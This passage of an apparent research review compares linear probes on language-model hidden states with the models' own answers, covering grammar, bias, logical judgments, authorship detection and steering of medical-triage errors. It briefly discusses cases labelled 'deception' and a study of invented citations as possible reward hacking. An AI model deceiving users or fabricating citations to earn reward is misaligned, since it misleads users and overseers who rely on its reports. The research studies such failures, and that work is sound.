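Perhaps the probes measured the wrong property. BLiMP tests whether sentences are grammatical, and a probe can be trained to predict that directly. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained a linear probe to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. In six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, the probe predicted grammaticality on BLiMP and two other English grammar benchmarks better than the models' sentence probabilities did.

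On BLiMP, probe score and sentence probability were only weakly to moderately related, with a rank correlation between 0.23 and 0.31, depending on the model. One reason is that a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how plausible its meaning is. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is a mistake people often make, so it may well be more probable than a correct sentence with an unusual meaning. Consistent with this, probability separated plausible grammatical sentences from implausible ones better than the probe did.

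Hidden states and outputs are still related, despite the low correlation. A second probe predicted a sentence's probability from its final hidden state, explaining between 51% and 68% of the variation. The hidden states contain information about both grammar and probability, and the labels a researcher chooses determine which one a probe extracts.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, compared 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Their probe used only the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It beat a probe with shuffled labels by at least five points on 13% of BLiMP's sets of sentence pairs in the smallest model and on 94% in Qwen3-14B. They also used the probe to choose between the two sentences in each pair. Its accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of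 sentence probability to 6.9 points above it. This difference generally shifted in the probe's favor as models got larger (a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size).

Li and Kim also tried to make the probe fail by training it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had only learned to detect probability should have dropped to chance, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. They conclude that probabilities can understate how well a model represents grammar. But by the same comparison, probes understate what small models can do, so ranking models by probe score alone would exaggerate the differences between small and large ones.

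### How much of the internal geometry outputs reveal

Researchers can also test the relationship in the other direction, by trying to infer a model's internal organization from its answers. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using a vocabulary of 5,000 common nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

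In the forced-choice task, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Over 313 trials per noun, it compared that noun with every other noun in the vocabulary exactly once. In the free-association task, the model wrote five words related to a given noun, 126 times for each noun. In both tasks, two nouns counted as similar if they led the model to similar responses. The researchers then checked whether these similar pairs also had similar hidden states.

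| What predicts the similarity of hidden states | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of fixed word embeddings | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT's hidden states | 0.11 |

Forced choices reveal a fair amount about a model's hidden states, while free associations reveal no more about them than off-the-shelf word embeddings do. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the data. Every forced choice comes from the same 5,000 nouns, so any two nouns are easy to compare. Free associations can be any word, so two related nouns may share few responses. A weak match between outputs and hidden states can therefore result from a task that collects too little comparable information.

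The top row shows that other models' hidden states predicted a model's internal geometry much better than its own answers did, presumably because all the models learned similar facts about what words mean. Some of the 0.43 must reflect this shared knowledge. To isolate what was specific to each model, the researchers first predicted the similarities from the other models' hidden states, FastText and BERT, which explained 56.9% of the variation for held-out nouns. Adding the model's own behaviour raised this to 58.7%. The gain was consistent but small, and nearly all of it came from forced choices.

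This study compares pairs of words within a model, while the null result of Agarwal and colleagues concerns differences between models, so the two don't conflict. The study is also correlational, so it doesn't show that the choices depended on those hidden states.

### Bias in embeddings and bias in applications

The same question came up earlier in research on social bias. Many researchers measured and reduced bias in word embeddings, and assumed that this would make the systems built on them fairer. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption on hundreds of trained systems.

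The researchers measured bias in the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares average cosine similarities. For example, it can check whether male words are closer to career words than to family words, and whether the reverse holds for female words. They then made the embeddings more or less biased, trained a system on each version, and measured how much worse it performed for one group than another. Some systems identified who a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", where "she" may refer to the farmer. Others detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

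No correlation held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. The clearest positive correlation was in the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings, where the embedding test and the application both concerned gender and careers. It disappeared with fastText, which builds its embeddings from parts of words. For English hate speech, the share of hateful posts the system caught correlated positively when the researchers altered the finished embeddings, but negatively when they altered the training text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to measure bias in the application directly.

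Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the embedding test and the application test had usually not measured the same bias. When they took the words for the embedding test from the application's test data, they found moderate to high correlations for some applications and little or none for others. Mismatched measurements therefore explain only part of the null result. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) makes a similar case for language models. Using the same metrics for pre-trained models and prompted tasks, it found that biases in the models can carry over to the tasks.

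Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (September 2026) reported much stronger correlations for language models' hidden states in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. They fine-tuned models on harmless and harmful data, blended the resulting models in different proportions, and compared each version with the original. Because fine-tuning changes the geometry of the hidden states, they described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. They measured whether sentences about a social group had moved towards statements like "This person is trustworthy" or towards ones like "This person is unreliable".

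The table shows the correlation between this shift and the change in bias in the model's outputs. The correlation should be negative, because a lower shift value means that the group moved towards the negative statements. The first number is for training all the weights, and the second is for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Output measure | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
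| Harmful responses | −0.67 / −0.61 | −0.68 / −0.65 | −0.37 / −0.04 |
| Agreement with stereotypes | −0.82 / −0.77 | −0.84 / −0.75 | −0.34 / −0.14 |
| Toxic continuations | −0.19 / −0.43 | −0.62 / −0.50 | −0.31 / −0.25 |

Fifteen of the 18 correlations were statistically significant. The measure also correlated with the three output measures (−0.58, −0.87 and −0.38) across 21 versions of Llama that the researchers trained separately instead of blending. The measure takes about three minutes per model, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the output benchmarks.

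The design probably helped in two ways. All versions of a model came from the same original, which removes most of the encoding differences that complicate comparisons between unrelated models, and the researchers deliberately produced large differences in bias. But the harmful training data changed the hidden states and the outputs together, so the two could correlate even if the biased outputs didn't depend on the measured associations. Jeliński and colleagues leave the causal question open, and they have not ruled out that part of the shift reflects how readily a model refuses requests. In the separately trained versions, most of the change occurred between no harmful data and 10%. They therefore recommend the measure for detecting biased training, not for judging its severity or which groups it affected.

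A model's associations can also fail to predict its decisions when both are measured from its outputs. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest high social status. When made to split 100 probability points between possible schools or universities, Gemini gave high-status ones 62 points more for elite surnames than for common ones. But when the models assessed applicants with identical qualifications for jobs, fellowships, university places or legal aid, the surname made almost no difference. In five of the eight models, including Gemini and Claude, the effect was within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero.

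Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the size of the effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.633). Eight models are far too few to estimate this correlation (95% confidence interval about −0.59 to 0.79). The results for individual models are more informative. Gemini clearly associates these surnames with status, but they barely affect its decisions when it is given relevant qualifications. A probe for status would probably have found the same association, and checking it against the schools question would have seemed to confirm that the model is biased. Only the test with real decisions showed that the bias had almost no effect on them.

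## Why a probe can be right when the model's answer is wrong

Probe scores are a poor guide to how different models behave, but within a single model a probe often gets an answer right when the model gets it wrong. The right answer may be present in the model's hidden states but not in its output scores. Or it may be present in the output scores too, but the researcher reads them too crudely to notice. Anyone with the token scores can correct the second problem, while detecting the first requires access to the hidden states.

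### Early evidence that disagreements have several causes

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early models. In their example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while a linear probe puts the chance that "yes" is correct at 0.1. Some researchers had described such cases as lying. Liu and colleagues divided them into three kinds:

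- Confabulation: the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is confident and right. The quotation marks are theirs, because they do not claim that the model intends anything.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

The tests used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true and false claims (CREAK). The last column of the table shows results for a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities, with weights chosen on separate examples. A dash means that averaging did not improve on the probe.

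| Questions | Model | Model's answers | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Adding the model's answers to the probe's helped on SciQ, which suggests that the answers drew on information the linear probe missed. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was unsure. Cases of "deception" were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many confident errors.

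The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples and the model did not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its answers became 6.9% more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7% ahead on BoolQ. Much of the probe's lead could therefore have come from training on labelled examples. But fine-tuning changes the model, so this does not prove that the right answers were already in the original output.

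The way the researchers read the model's answers may also have affected the probe's lead. On SciQ they compared the probabilities of two answers to the same question, whereas on CREAK the model had to choose between "true" and "false". A preference for one of those words regardless of the claim could push the model's accuracy towards 50%. The probe led by 3 to 5 points on SciQ and by 12 to 21 points on CREAK, which is consistent with such a preference. But the probe had almost no lead on BoolQ, which used the same two words, and accuracy alone doesn't measure how well the underlying probabilities ranked the claims.

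### A model that said yes 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured that ranking directly. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 were valid. The other 600 each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as a negation or two swapped nouns. The arguments came in 30 logical structures, and they always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data.

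The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time. Its logit margin still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, and a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.964.

The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always answered YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer switches. Villuri and colleagues therefore fitted a new cut-off on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. The new cut-off was about 2.93, so an answer counted as YES only when the odds for YES exceeded about 19 to 1. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

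Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments, explains why accuracy stops at about 81%. Suppose the margins for valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d′ standard deviations apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

best possible accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

Sensitivity, measured by d′, does not change when the threshold moves. For Qwen3-0.6B's margin, d′ was 1.72, which gives an AUC of 0.89 and a best accuracy just over 80%, close to what the researchers observed. The probe was right 89.8% of the time. The threshold therefore accounts for about 31 points of the 40-point accuracy gap between the model and the probe, and information missing from the margin accounts for about 9.

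Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the fitted cut-off. The average margin moved from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893). Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, which is more than any cut-off could achieve, so the reasoning probably added computation.

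The wording of a prompt can shift the threshold too. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A cut-off has to be refitted for each wording, because one fitted to a different phrasing gave only 63% to 75% accuracy when the two phrasings' average margins were two standard deviations apart. The base version of the 0.6B model, which had not been trained on human preferences, already answered YES almost every time, so that training did not create the problem.

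The probe partly detected how plausible a conclusion sounds by itself. False conclusions often sound less plausible, so a probe on hidden states from prompts without the premises still reached an AUC of 0.817. When the false conclusion only swapped who did what, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. In those cases, at least, the hidden states reflect whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

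### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are at chance, comparing the margin with a probe can distinguish three explanations:

| Explanation | Logit margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Separates right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Separates right from wrong | Only a method that uses hidden states |
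| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that works with this model's existing states |

A model can be both miscalibrated and partly concealing its verdict, as Qwen3-0.6B was on the logic problems. In larger versions, both problems shrank:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of forced-choice answers | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
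| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

The 8B model's free-form answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. A researcher who looked only at the text might have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

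The probe's small lead at 4B still had some practical value. The model got 82 problems wrong, and the probe classified 52 of them (63.4%) correctly. Since the probe was right on 95.0% of all problems, it must also have been wrong on about 30 that the model got right. This partial mismatch between their errors resembles the heterogeneity that Liu and colleagues described.

Villuri and colleagues checked that the comparison can also give a negative result, using a task about an ant that moves around a grid. The model read a list of moves and judged a claim about the ant's final position. Each false position was the true end point of another path, so the claim alone gave no clue, and a probe with access only to the claim scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost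 no signal for either to detect.

On the easy mazes, with paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead of about 0.12 is larger than any on the logic problems, and the margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Villuri and colleagues describe the information that the output doesn't reveal as "real but thin". That fits the logic problems, but the easy mazes suggest that more of the verdict can be missing from the output when a model has only partly worked out the answer.

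The choice of answer labels caused a different failure. The 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one order of the options when "B" meant a supported conclusion and "A" an unsupported one. This means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly, but backwards. Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking, but swapping the two labels would.

### When the output is a written answer

A longer answer may contain many more clues to its own correctness than a one-word answer does. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which two leading language models then marked. For the 4B model, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking. Hidden states reached only 0.818, and adding them to the text features did not improve the prediction. The failed conclusions were mostly fragments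 or half-finished, which is easy to spot from the text.

Poor labels can also create a signal. When the researchers labeled conclusions by counting shared keywords instead, the probe reached 0.856 on new structures, but the text features reached 0.870 because the labels depended on the wording. A probe on a written answer is evidence of internal knowledge only if it outperforms what anyone could learn by reading that answer.

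*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a probe trained to tell a model's invented citations from real ones. Its AUC was 0.895 on requests about obscure but real topics and on unanswerable requests. A probe for question difficulty scored 0.530 on the same citations, so difficulty does not explain the result. The citation probe may still have detected something in the wording, such as unusual titles or names, which a control for difficulty would not catch.

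A second probe in that study, trained on general true and false statements, distinguished true from false in new statements of that kind with an AUC of 0.947. On citations, it did no better than a probe that used no labels. Even if hidden states reveal that a citation is invented, researchers can't assume that a general truth probe will detect this.

### What hidden states add to other signals

People who want to detect errors need to know how much hidden states improve on everything else they could measure. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define this improvement as

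gain = AUC(output signals + hidden states) − AUC(output signals)

The output signals include the prompt, the answer, its form and text, and confidence measures such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. The probe and the predictor that uses these signals are trained on the same labels, so the probe has no training advantage.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. One was multiple choice. The other was a recall task in which the models had to give the official identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist.

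| Task | Model | Output signals | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall | Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states appeared to perform much better on recall than on multiple choice, but they added much less to output signals on recall, where output signals alone left little to improve. For Qwen, knowing which identifier the model wrote was enough to give an AUC of 0.983, partly because the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. The relative gains were similar on the two tasks. Adding hidden states reduced the pairs of answers that output signals ranked wrongly by about 14% on recall and by 16% to 17% on multiple choice.

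The measured gain from adding hidden states depends heavily on the baseline. When Li and colleagues gave Llama's multiple-choice baseline only the text of the chosen option, the gain was 0.060. It fell to 0.039 when they included the whole response, in which Llama often explained its choice. Removing the confidence measures also made hidden states appear more useful, even though the combined detector got worse. The gain depends on the type of probe too. With a small neural network instead of a linear probe, Qwen's multiple-choice gain fell to 0.0045, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

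Hidden states may be more useful before the model has stated an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Adding hidden states to token probabilities raised the AUC for predicting correct answers by 0.153. When the baseline also included features of the question, the gain was only 0.053, and its uncertainty interval included zero. But among responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens, hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features. Only 45 of these responses were wrong, so the estimate is imprecise, but the low end of the interval for the gain is still 0.129.

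### Answers that rank cases backwards

A badly placed threshold can reduce accuracy to 50%, but it can't push the AUC below 0.5, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) raises this objection to the threshold account after finding several models whose scores are in the wrong order.

The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with the versions that developers had post-trained to act as assistants. The score for each text was the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. Laubrock converted each AUC to d′, where 0 is chance and a negative value means that human texts tended to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts did.

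| Source of the judgment | Chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, median | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | −0.36 | −0.02 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B, post-trained | −0.81 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | −0.68 | −0.36 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | −0.80 | −1.01 | −0.02 |

A d′ of −1.01 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24, which means that in roughly three of every four pairs of human and AI newspaper texts, the post-trained Qwen3 scored the human text as more AI-like.

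In Laubrock's pilot study, commercial models showed both kinds of failure. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI chat messages, but with all five prompts, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude at most 14%. Claude's confidence ratings still ranked the messages well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, so its main problem was the threshold. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which a poorly chosen threshold can't explain.

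Like the models' answers, a probe trained on the newspaper texts ranked the chat messages backwards, with a median d′ of −0.46 at the last token of the prompt in the two Gemma models. Classifiers that only counted words did the same. Features that mark AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat. Most post-trained models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, but in these chats the AI messages were less formal than the students' messages. It would therefore be too strong to say that these models correctly represent who wrote each text and report the opposite.

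The chat probe, in contrast, had learned from labelled chats which features to use, and the models had not. Giving the models 16 labelled examples raised their d′ reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chats, which fits this explanation. The examples improved the ranking here, whereas in the logic experiment they mainly moved the threshold.

A second task, with public data, is better evidence that a model can fail to use what it represents. Laubrock asked models to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every base model, a probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly, which for this data set means a d′ of 4.54. The answers were often much worse:

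| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" almost every time, so their thresholds were also badly placed. But Apertus also ranked the statements backwards. A probe trained on simple statements without "not" ranked the negated statements backwards in both models, as though it detected only whether the city and country belong together. This could explain Apertus's ranking if its answers relied on the same association, because a true statement like the one about Bokaro would then look false. Laubrock did not check whether the answers agreed with this probe on individual statements.

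Post-training therefore improved one judgment but worsened the judgment of authorship, lowering d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The decline varied a lot, and only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed it under all three prompt wordings. A search of the post-training data for OLMo 2 and Apertus found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

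Laubrock then tested whether training data can set the direction of such a judgment by training several copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. One set also received 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments about news articles, and another received the same articles with random labels.

| Texts judged after training | d′ with correct labels | d′ with random labels |
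|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct training on news made the models better at judging similar texts but worse than chance at judging chats. Across the 300 chats, these models' answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a news probe fitted to the original base model. Training seems to have made the answers follow information already in the hidden states, even where that information was misleading. The experiment does not explain why ordinary post-training harmed authorship judgments, because training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

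Separating sensitivity from the threshold also lets us test how models use background information. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. Going from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would raise the log odds of "AI" by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77 for every text. Base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average. So a statement that contains no information about any particular text can change many of a model's answers while barely affecting how well it tells the texts apart.

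### Encoding the input and producing the answer

Instructions that alter an answer this much may change how a model encodes the text it is judging, or only how it turns that encoding into an answer. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) compared these possibilities in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*. Llama, OLMo and Qwen models made yes-or-no judgments about grammar, stereotypes, reasoning, world knowledge and characters' beliefs. The instruction came before the text, came after it, or was replaced by four examples. Linear probes predicted the correct judgment from the hidden states of either the text or the model's answer.

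Probe accuracy at the text tokens varied by at most 0.7 points in either direction between the three kinds of prompt, while accuracy at the answer tokens varied by up to 2.2 points. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the model's own accuracy was 0.62 at the answer tokens and −0.15 at the text tokens.

A probe at the answer tokens may agree with the model only because the hidden state there encodes the word "yes" or "no". Agreement was highest in the early layers, where a hidden state mostly reflects which word is present. Jayabahu therefore recommends separating the output symbol from the meaning of the answer, for example by changing which symbol means yes from trial to trial.

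Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention so that later tokens could not receive information from the instruction. Blocking it only for the text being judged lowered the models' accuracy by 4 points. Blocking it for the answer as well lowered accuracy by 58 points, from about 66% to about 8%. Guessing would give 50%, so most replies were presumably not valid answers, because the instruction to say yes or no could no longer affect them. Probe accuracy at the text tokens fell by only 0.8 points in both cases, which is better evidence that the instruction has little effect on how the model encodes the text.

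Laubrock's patching experiments, which exchanged hidden states between base and fine-tuned versions of the same model, support this view for authorship but not for every judgment. At layer 16 of 32, exchanging the states of the text did not change how well Apertus or OLMo 2 judged authorship, while exchanging the states after the text transferred the full difference between versions. For negated statements in OLMo 2, however, the fine-tuned model's states at the statement carried 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded these statements as well as how it answered. The result was the same when the statement came before the question, so seeing the task first does not explain the change in encoding.

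### Why estimates of hidden knowledge differ

Villuri and colleagues found that a probe adds little to a model's output scores, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a large gap on factual questions. Both use measures that give the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one, so the sizes of the gaps are roughly comparable. But the two experiments differ in almost every other respect:

| | Gekhman and colleagues | Villuri and colleagues |
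|---|---|---|
| Task | Recall an obscure fact | Judge a conclusion from given premises |
| Wrong answers | Up to 1,000 sampled from the model | One small change to a valid conclusion |
| Comparison | Answers to the same question | Conclusions from different problems |
| Models | 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
| Best output score | Probability of "correct" when checking an answer | Margin between YES and NO |
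| Probe's relative lead | 40% on average, 14% to 57% by model | 9% at 0.6B, 1% at 4B and 8B |

A threshold can't explain the larger gap, because Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question. A general preference for accepting answers would raise all the scores together without changing the ranking.

Model size alone doesn't explain the gap either. The lead in the logic experiment shrank as models grew, but on the factual questions Gemma's gap was about four times Llama's, although the two models are nearly the same size.

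The difficulty of the task probably matters more. The 4B and 8B models had almost mastered the logic problems, so a probe could add little. The models got most of the factual questions wrong. On the easy mazes, which the 0.6B model could only partly solve, the probe's relative lead was 20%, larger than Llama's on facts. A weak model may therefore have a large gap between probe and answer on either kind of task.

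The choice of candidate answers also put some output scores at a disadvantage in the factual experiment. The model had produced all the wrong answers but often not the reference answer. In those cases, scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them was almost certain to rank them badly. This does not affect the score from checking answers in the same way.

But the choice of labels may have weakened the checking score. Gekhman and colleagues asked the model to reply "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and used the probability of "A" as the score. In the logic experiment, only letter labels sometimes reversed the margin. A complete reversal is unlikely here, since the score still beat the other two, but words such as "yes" and "no" might have ranked the answers better. The probe also had the advantage of being trained. The same was true in the logic experiment, but the untrained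 margin there was already so good that it left little room for improvement.

A decisive experiment would run both tasks on the same models, from less than a billion parameters to the largest available. For every candidate answer, it would compare the probe with the yes–no margin under several wordings, and with a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but given only the output scores of the answer words. A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden state, so the scores for the whole vocabulary can reveal almost the entire final hidden state, and a classifier trained on them would be another probe. The experiment would also vary the number and source of the wrong answers, and include easy and hard problems of each kind.

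If the trained output classifier matched the probe on obscure facts, the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured would mostly reflect weak output scores. If the probe kept a large lead on those facts, even as models grew, the hidden states would contain knowledge that does not reach the output scores. If the lead depended only on how hard the problems were, whether factual or logical, both studies' conclusions would hold for the cases they tested.

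## What it shows when editing an internal state does or does not change the output

When a probe finds a correct answer that is missing from a model's output, a researcher can edit the hidden states and see whether the output improves. An improvement suggests that the model uses what the probe found, and no improvement suggests that it doesn't, but either conclusion can be wrong. An edit may fail because it is too weak, it targets the wrong direction, or another part of the network compensates for it. It may also succeed by making the network do something it never does on its own.

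### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct language models' errors in medical triage. They used 400 short cases with labels from three physicians. Of these cases, 144 contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a suicide risk. The models wrote free-form assessments, and a program searched these for phrases like "call 911" or "seen today". Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), while a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982.

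The researchers then tried to turn missed hazards into detected ones by several methods:

- Concept steering used a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. For each case, the researchers overrode the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard.
- Feature steering used a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen. The researchers set 20 hazard-related features to their average level on detected hazards.
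- Direction steering added a direction to Qwen's hidden state, in one experiment at layer 22 and in another at layer 23. The direction runs from the average state on missed hazards to the average state on detected ones. Its strength is the length of the added vector.

The table shows how many missed hazards each edit corrected and how many detected hazards it caused the model to miss, alongside the results of a random edit of the same kind. The concept steering results cover only physician-written cases.

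| Edit | Corrected | Lost | Random edit: corrected | Random edit: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported | not reported |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported | not reported |
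| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run | not run |

Concept steering did no better than random edits. Oddly, its best setting turned the hazard concepts off. The direction at layer 23 did no better than a random one at strength 1, but at strength 5 it produced a net gain of 10 cases, compared with a net loss of 6 for a random direction. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards, that its behaviour falls 53 percentage points short of this knowledge, and that current methods can correct only a minority of the errors.

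### What those failures leave open

The 53-point gap is an AUC of 98.2% minus a detection rate of 45.1%, but only the detection rate depends on the model's threshold. A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy of 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 errors were undetected hazards, the probe would have detected 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. The model's rate of 45% is also too low, because the program missed warnings such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose to 73%. The gap is therefore between 17 and 27 points, and the probe had the advantage of training on labelled cases.

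The probe might also have learned where each text came from. Physicians wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the hazards, and the other half were real patient messages with only 12 hazards. A probe that detected nothing except the source would score

AUC = (132/144)(188/256) + ½ [(132/144)(68/256) + (12/144)(188/256)] ≈ 0.83

where the second term counts ties as half. That is well short of 0.982. An AUC of 0.982 means that the probe misranked roughly 670 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazardous and a harmless case. If all of these errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which physicians wrote both cases, the AUC for those pairs would still be about 0.92. So the source can't explain most of the result. For the real messages, though, the same calculation allows an AUC as low as 0.7, so the probe's performance on them is much less certain.

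A more serious concern is that the probe may be detecting word choice. Its AUC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, where a hidden state mostly reflects which words are present. The probe can easily classify a message that mentions an overdose, even if the model hasn't worked out what the patient needs. The probe's score is therefore weak evidence that Qwen had recognized the hazards it failed to report.

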